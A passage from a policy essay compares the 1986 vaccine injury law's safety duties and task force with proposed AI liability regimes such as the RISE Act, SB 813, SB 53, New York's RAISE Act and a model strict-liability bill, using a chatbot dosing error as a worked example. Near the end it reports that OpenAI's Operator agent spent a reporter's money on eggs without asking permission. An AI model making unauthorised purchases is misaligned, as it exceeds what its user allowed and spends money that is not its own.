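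The other was the polio vaccine. The oral vaccine, made from weakened live virus, paralysed about eight Americans a year in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1997 the CDC recommended starting children on inactivated vaccine, which contains killed virus and cannot cause polio. From 2000 it recommended only inactivated vaccine for routine use. The last case of paralytic polio caught from the oral vaccine inside the United States was in 1999.

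Both changes were what the mandate called for, but it is much harder to show that the mandate caused them. Japan had used acellular pertussis vaccines since 1981, and the FDA had licensed a stronger inactivated polio vaccine in late 1987, just before the mandate took effect. The polio switch therefore depended more on new official advice than on a new product. Wild polio had also disappeared from the Americas, so the oral vaccine had become the main cause of polio there.

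The strongest evidence that the mandate had an effect is NIH's work on pertussis. In the early 1990s, NIH's infectious disease institute helped pay for large trials of acellular vaccines in Italy and Sweden, which gave the FDA evidence that the vaccines protected infants. The mandate is plausibly linked to the trials through John La Montagne, who chaired the task force and directed the institute's division of microbiology and infectious diseases. But NIH funds vaccine research anyway, and the task force did not credit the mandate with the trials in its summary.

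The Task Force on Safer Childhood Vaccines contrasted the slow progress on pertussis with hepatitis B, for which makers had replaced a vaccine derived from human blood with a genetically engineered one in less than ten years. But the FDA had licensed the engineered vaccine in July 1986, before Congress passed the Act. The task force said pertussis had taken longer partly because the necessary technology had not existed ten years earlier. This explanation is only partly convincing given Japan's experience, although American regulators wanted better evidence that the vaccines worked in infants.

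Protection from the acellular pertussis vaccine fades faster than protection from the old one, which is one reason whooping cough has returned in some years. The United States recorded more than 48,000 cases in 2012. The switch left some older children less well protected, but it still counts as a success under § 300aa-27 because the mandate requires only fewer and less serious adverse reactions.

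Without regular reports to Congress, HHS and its critics can say little about what the mandate achieved. A report from 1991 or 1993 might have shown whether HHS funded the pertussis trials because of § 300aa-27 or would have done so anyway.

### A lawsuit revives the task force

A person can try to force the Secretary to act by filing a citizen suit under § 300aa-31 in a federal district court after 60 days' notice. ICAN served such a notice, *HHS Vaccine Safety Responsibilities and Notice Pursuant to 42 U.S.C. § 300aa-31*, in October 2017, but its two suits the following year were about access to documents.

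Flores sued directly under the provision. He sent his notice on 15 March 2025 and filed suit in May, asking the court to order the Secretary to set up the task force and send reports to Congress. By then the Secretary was Kennedy, who had helped bring the 2018 case over the same reports. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded and that publishes The Defender, paid for the suit.

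Flores's complaint contained much that the case did not need, including a suggestion that vaccines had caused the rise in autism, which large studies do not support. Its main point was simply that the law says the Secretary "shall establish" a task force, and there wasn't one. Flores might have had more trouble showing that the lack of a task force had harmed him personally, as federal courts require even when a statute lets "any person" sue. He wrote that he no longer trusted vaccines and had moved from California to Nevada so that his child could attend high school without them, but a judge might have doubted that the missing task force caused either.

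According to The Defender, HHS announced the task force's return on 14 August 2025, one day before its response to the suit was due, and Flores dropped the case, so no judge ruled on it. HHS had gone without the task force for 27 years and revived it within three months of the suit. But the defendant had wanted much the same thing as the plaintiff since at least 2018, so the case is weak evidence that a citizen suit could move an unwilling Secretary. Mari Serebrov made the sceptical case in the headline of an article for the trade publication BioWorld, *Lawsuit provides excuse to revive vaccine safety task force* (2025).

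HHS presented the decision as a commitment to "rigorous science, continuous improvement, and the trust of American families", a phrase from the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, who chairs the new task force. The task force would work with the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines on safer vaccines, better production and better reporting of adverse reactions. HHS promised Congress a report within two years, by August 2027, and updates every two years after that. There was no public sign of the first report by early December 2026.

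The revived body could do useful work, since the country had no panel with this job. But some of the people who pressed for it have a very different goal from improving vaccines. In its letter of March 2026, ICAN asked HHS to drop any vaccine from the childhood schedule if its maker could not meet new testing standards, including large placebo-controlled trials, within two years. For a long-established vaccine, such a trial would mean leaving some children unprotected against a known disease, which most doctors would refuse to do.

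ICAN also wanted HHS to end its vaccine mandates and to replace routine recommendations with individual decisions by doctors and patients. Neither proposal would make any vaccine safer. Section 300aa-27 is about developing and refining vaccines and reducing the risk of reactions to them. Giving fewer vaccines would mean fewer reactions, but it is hard to read the section as requiring that, especially since the same Act set up a National Vaccine Program to prevent infectious disease through immunization.

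### The executive order of August 2026

The same disagreement over what "safer" means surrounds the executive order that President Trump signed on 10 August 2026. He called for fewer recommended childhood vaccines and separate measles, mumps and rubella shots, and pressed states to weaken their vaccine requirements (Mosbergen, *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, TIME, 2026). The order went against the advice of medical groups, according to Euronews' *Trump signs order calling for fewer childhood vaccines* (2026).

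Kennedy had already tried to cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 18 to 11. According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical organisations sued and blocked the cut, at least temporarily. CSPI worried that even an unsuccessful appeal would leave parents unsure which vaccines the government recommends, making outbreaks more likely. Stein (2026), in *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids*, presented the order as another attempt after these defeats.

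The order gives an HHS task force a role in federal vaccine recommendations. *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, calls it "a new HHS task force", so it is unclear whether this is the one HHS revived in 2025. If it is, its work would go well beyond § 300aa-27, which lets the task force advise the Secretary on making vaccines safer but does not put it in charge of the schedule. KFF expected the order to have no immediate or sweeping effect, because courts had blocked similar moves and states increasingly set their own vaccine policies without following federal advice.

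Of the order's parts, splitting the MMR vaccine comes closest to refining a product. Merck stopped selling the three separate vaccines in the United States in 2009, so makers would have to bring them back to the market. Children would need more injections and wait longer for full protection. The test in § 300aa-27 is whether vaccines cause fewer serious reactions, and there is no good evidence that separate shots do.

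## Liability protection in return for disclosure: the AI proposals

Vaccine makers keep most of their protection from lawsuits whether or not anyone carries out the safety duties enacted in 1986. Congress could write an AI law differently, so that a developer that failed to disclose would lose its protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a similar bill in 2025.

Few writers have compared the Act directly with AI liability, and those who have focus mainly on how it compensates people, rather than on its duties to report adverse events or inform families. *Who Foots the Bill?* (Tran, 2025) proposes a publicly funded no-fault scheme for regulatory sandboxes, in which governments let companies test AI products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Victims often prove negligence by pointing to a broken rule, which is harder if the regulator has suspended it. Tran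 argues that a government that sets up a sandbox shares responsibility for any harm, much as it does when it promotes vaccination. Unlike the 1986 shield, the scheme would leave companies' existing liability in place.

Sie (2025), in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, takes a strict view of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, in which a patient can sue only someone who breached a duty to her. If AI contributes to her injury and nobody was at fault, she has no claim, so Sie proposes compensating her through a programme like the one for vaccine injuries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers vaccine compensation, nuclear liability and environmental liability as possible models for AI harms that cross borders.

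Tran also compares AI developers to the vaccine makers that lawsuits drove out of the market in the 1980s. The comparison may be fair for start-ups, but it fits the largest developers badly. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new systems, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The RISE Act

Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (S. 2081), or RISE Act, in the U.S. Senate on 12 June 2025. It would protect AI developers when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. The professional must hold a licence, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment when using tools. The bill's broad definition of a developer includes a company that trains a model, one that modifies it, and one that only sells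 it under its own brand.

The developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's "errors". These include false, misleading or incomplete outputs of a kind that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and the product's failure to do something it is presented as able to do. Negligence law normally holds companies responsible for foreseeable harm, so the bill would remove the most ordinary claim an injured client could bring.

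In return, the developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, testing, performance, intended uses and limits, and the developer's safeguards against errors. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the system prompt, which is text the model receives before a user's question, and the guidance for people whose ratings help train the model. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals clearly about known limitations and failure modes.

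The bill gives no immunity to a developer that never publishes these documents. A developer that has published them must update them within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering "a new and material failure mode". If it misses that deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

RISE would not protect reckless or wilful misconduct. It would also leave in place state-law claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and anything outside professional use. For example, a mother who asks a consumer chatbot about her child's fever would keep whatever claims state law gives her.

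In the press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and stressed that professionals must still verify what the AI produces. This is partly reasonable, because a doctor can catch errors that a layperson would miss, especially when given an honest account of the product's weaknesses.

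But the patient chose neither the product nor its developer. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that users harmed by an AI system can switch to a competitor, while third parties don't have that leverage. A patient falls between the two, since she can change doctors but will rarely know which software they use. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests a shield limited to claims by people who had a contract with the developer. RISE would also bar claims by patients, who usually have no such contract.

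The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, showed no further activity as of July 2026. The bill was to have taken effect on 1 December 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Audits and incident reports

California's SB 813, as amended in May 2025, would use outside audits instead of the published documents that RISE relies on. The state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI developers. A developer that passed an audit could use its certificate as a defence in California lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The organisations could suspend or revoke certificates, and the attorney general could bar any organisation that used obsolete methods or had grown too close to the industry.

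SB 813 would at least have auditors check the developer's work before anyone was hurt. Haykel sees several problems with it. The auditors need developers as paying clients, so they might compete by being lenient, and the attorney general may not know enough about AI to notice. An audit could also go out of date within weeks as models improve. Since the scheme is voluntary, the developers most in need of an audit could stay out, although they would then face ordinary lawsuits.

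Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI backed, is more generous to developers. It would give those with the most powerful models a way to avoid liability even for mass harm, according to *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*, a hostile article in the conservative magazine The New American.

In 2025 California and New York enacted laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents without offering a liability shield in return. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and also require them to adopt safety frameworks. In California a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers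 that break the rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under both state laws, a developer that fails to report can be fined, but it has no immunity to lose. This is closer to how the FDA regulates vaccine makers than to anything in the 1986 shield. The state laws concentrate on catastrophes and loss of control, so they would miss most of the everyday errors that RISE covers.

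### Congress in late 2026

As journalists have described them, none of the main federal proposals of late 2026 offers immunity in return for disclosure. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that one House measure would require developers of advanced AI to accept outside audits and report incidents. None of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

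In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the developer challenge that decision in court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also override state AI laws and that the senators had not published its text.

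Tort law is mostly state law, so that federal override, if broad, could bar claims against developers without requiring any disclosure in return. A partial example is the proposed moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, it would have stopped states from placing "legal impediments" on AI, including on liability. The newer drafts might do the same, depending on wording that the senators have yet to settle.

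In June, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the California Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In October, however, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

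### Strict liability and negligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants to increase developers' liability rather than limit it. In July 2026 it published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. Under the bill, a frontier developer would have to pay for catastrophic harm even if it had taken all reasonable care. This is strict liability, the rule courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The bill covers harm that includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries could occur in one event or over twelve months.

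Under the institute's bill, victims could collect the full award from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. The bill would exempt hospitals, app makers and ordinary users, though other laws would still apply to them. The institute argues in a summary of the bill that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model, so the bill would void those terms. RISE, by contrast, would leave the professional responsible. Publishing a model card would not protect a developer under the institute's bill. For smaller harms, the institute's companion bill would apply ordinary product-liability rules to frontier models.

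Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, which makes a developer pay for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. He worries that strict liability would lead developers to hold back useful abilities, because they would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Negligence also applies where product liability may not, for example when thieves steal a model that its developer guarded poorly, or when a company uses a dangerous model internally.

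Ramakrishnan would have courts fill two gaps in existing negligence law. Developers would owe a duty of care in some cases where a model causes financial or emotional harm by acting much as a human wrongdoer would, such as by defrauding a customer. If a model had clearly malfunctioned, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

Ramakrishnan also makes the best argument for a trade like RISE, although he does not propose one. A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to investigate its models' dangers or tell anyone about them, since its own findings could become evidence against it. Immunity would reduce that fear. But RISE's 30-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers a problem, so the bill's wording seems to mean that a developer could avoid the deadline by not looking for problems, though a court might treat deliberate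 ignorance as reckless. Instead of immunity, Ramakrishnan proposes that the government or neutral experts check that developers are investigating the risks properly.

### Four points of comparison

The table sets these designs beside the Act. Its entries are readings of the texts, and for the bills no court has tested them.

| Design | Who performs the safety duty | Does failure cost the company its protection? | Who checks | Who pays the injured if they cannot sue the company? |
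|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Act of 1986 | HHS, clinics and vaccine makers | Mostly no | The FDA checks makers; anyone can sue the Secretary; nobody routinely checks clinics' reporting | A fund that a tax on vaccines supports |
| RISE Act | The developer | Yes, if it never publishes; a late update matters only if it causes harm | A court, after someone is hurt | The professional, if at fault; otherwise nobody |
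| SB 813 | The developer | Yes, if it loses its certificate | Private auditors under the attorney general | No fund |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer | It has no protection to lose, but faces penalties | State officials | Ordinary lawsuits remain |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | No separate duty to disclose | It has no protection to lose | Courts and the attorney general | The developer remains liable |

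RISE is better than the 1986 Act in one important respect, because the company that receives the protection must also perform the duties, and can lose the protection if it doesn't. In 1986 Congress gave the most important duty, promoting safer vaccines, to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The department could not find its reports to Congress on that duty, and no vaccine maker lost anything as a result.

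The Act is better on the other two points because it has public agencies that receive reports and a fund for people who cannot sue. RISE has neither, so a developer could leave a misleadingly incomplete model card up for years before an injured client's lawyer challenged it.

### A chatbot that gives the wrong dose

Suppose three hospitals use the same chatbot to answer doctors' questions about drug doses. At the first, a baby weighing 5 kg needs 75 mg of intravenous acetaminophen (paracetamol). The drug comes at 10 mg per millilitre, so the right volume is 7.5 ml, but the chatbot mixes up the units and recommends 75 ml. A tired doctor orders it, and the baby suffers liver damage. The hospital tells the developer on 1 March. The same thing happens at the second hospital on 20 March and at the third on 15 April.

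Under a law modeled on the Act, each hospital would record the date and the chatbot's version in the baby's chart, as a clinic records a vaccine's lot number. If the government had listed severe overdoses as reportable, the hospital and the developer would both have to report each one, and an official reading the reports might notice that all three babies got ten times the right dose. But a hospital that did not report would face no penalty, and the developer would keep its liability shield. If the developer itself carelessly failed to report, it might lose only its protection from punitive damages. The parents would claim from the fund without having to prove fault.

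RISE would not require anyone to record which version the doctor used or to report the overdose to the government. Other laws might, particularly if the FDA regulated the chatbot as a medical device. The first hospital told the developer voluntarily, and if it hadn't, the developer might not have known.

The developer could estimate how common the error was more easily than anyone can estimate how common an adverse event is from VAERS reports, which don't include a count of everyone vaccinated. A developer that runs the chatbot on its own servers and keeps the logs can count every question about acetaminophen and check the answers. If 20,000 doctors' questions produced 40 tenfold errors, the rate would be one in 500. But RISE would not require the developer to calculate or publish this rate, and if the hospitals ran their own copies, the developer might not have the logs.

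The developer's protection depends on the dates:

- **The first baby.** The developer is immune if it had published the required documents and did not already know of the problem.
- **The second baby.** It is probably still immune, because it has until 31 March to update its documents. The parents could argue that leaving the chatbot running after the first report was reckless.
- **The third baby.** If the developer has not updated its documents, it can lose its immunity. The parents must show that the missing update caused the overdose, so they would have to persuade a court that the doctor would have seen the new warning and checked the dose.

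The bill requires the developer to update its documents but does not expressly require it to fix the chatbot. If the developer had added a warning about unit errors by 31 March, it might have kept its immunity for the third baby even though the chatbot still gave the same wrong answer. A court could find that reckless, but the parents would have to prove it. They might also argue that the immunity never applied because the doctor copied the dose without thinking, and so was not a "learned professional" exercising independent judgment. These are all inferences from the bill's text.

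The parents could still sue the doctor, and would probably win over an error this obvious. But if the error were so subtle that a careful doctor would miss it, the doctor would not be negligent, the developer would be immune, and the family would get nothing. Sie's no-fault programme would cover that family.

The stricter laws would not help much either. Injuries to three babies would fall far below the Future of Life Institute's threshold for catastrophic harm, and the developer would probably not have to report them under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But under Ramakrishnan's version of negligence, the parents could get their case against the developer to a jury by showing that the chatbot had plainly malfunctioned.

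### Where the analogy breaks down

The FDA reviews a vaccine before anyone can sell it, and part of the maker's liability shield depends on following FDA law. RISE gives no regulator a comparable role. A developer must write its model card to industry standards and at least as rigorously as its peers, but Haykel notes that disclosure practices still vary widely. A card with little detail might meet this standard if every other developer's card were similar.

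Developers' own testing is a poor substitute for a regulator's approval. Haykel gives the example of Operator, an AI agent that OpenAI had cleared for limited release with a safeguard against unauthorised purchases. It spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without asking for permission. If it became law, the Senate negotiators' proposed power to block a model would be closer to what the FDA does.

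A vaccine is also a fairly stable product. Its maker produces it in numbered batches to a formula the FDA has licensed, and each batch is meant to match the last. An AI developer can change a product's behaviour overnight by rewriting its system prompt. RISE partly addresses this by requiring the developer to publish that prompt. But the 30-day allowance seems to let a new version run for a month with documents that describe the old one. If the developer releases a new version every few weeks, the documents might never be fully up to date.

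Uses of an AI product also vary more than doses of a vaccine. A dose of MMR does roughly the same job in every child, whereas a doctor may ask a chatbot to summarise a letter and then to calculate a drug dose. If only 20,000 of a chatbot's ten million uses involved drug doses, its overall record would be weak evidence about the safety of its dosing advice. Useful monitoring would have to count each kind of use separately.

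The compensation fund is probably the hardest part to copy. Congress could tax vaccines by the dose and list the injuries most likely to qualify for payment. As Haykel points out, a general fund for AI would need payment schedules for harms as different as unauthorised purchases and disruption to a business. A fund limited to patients injured by medical AI would be much easier to design, and it would fill the gap RISE leaves when a doctor has done nothing wrong. Someone would still have to decide whether the AI caused the injury, and without a record of what it recommended, that could be as hard as it often is with vaccines.
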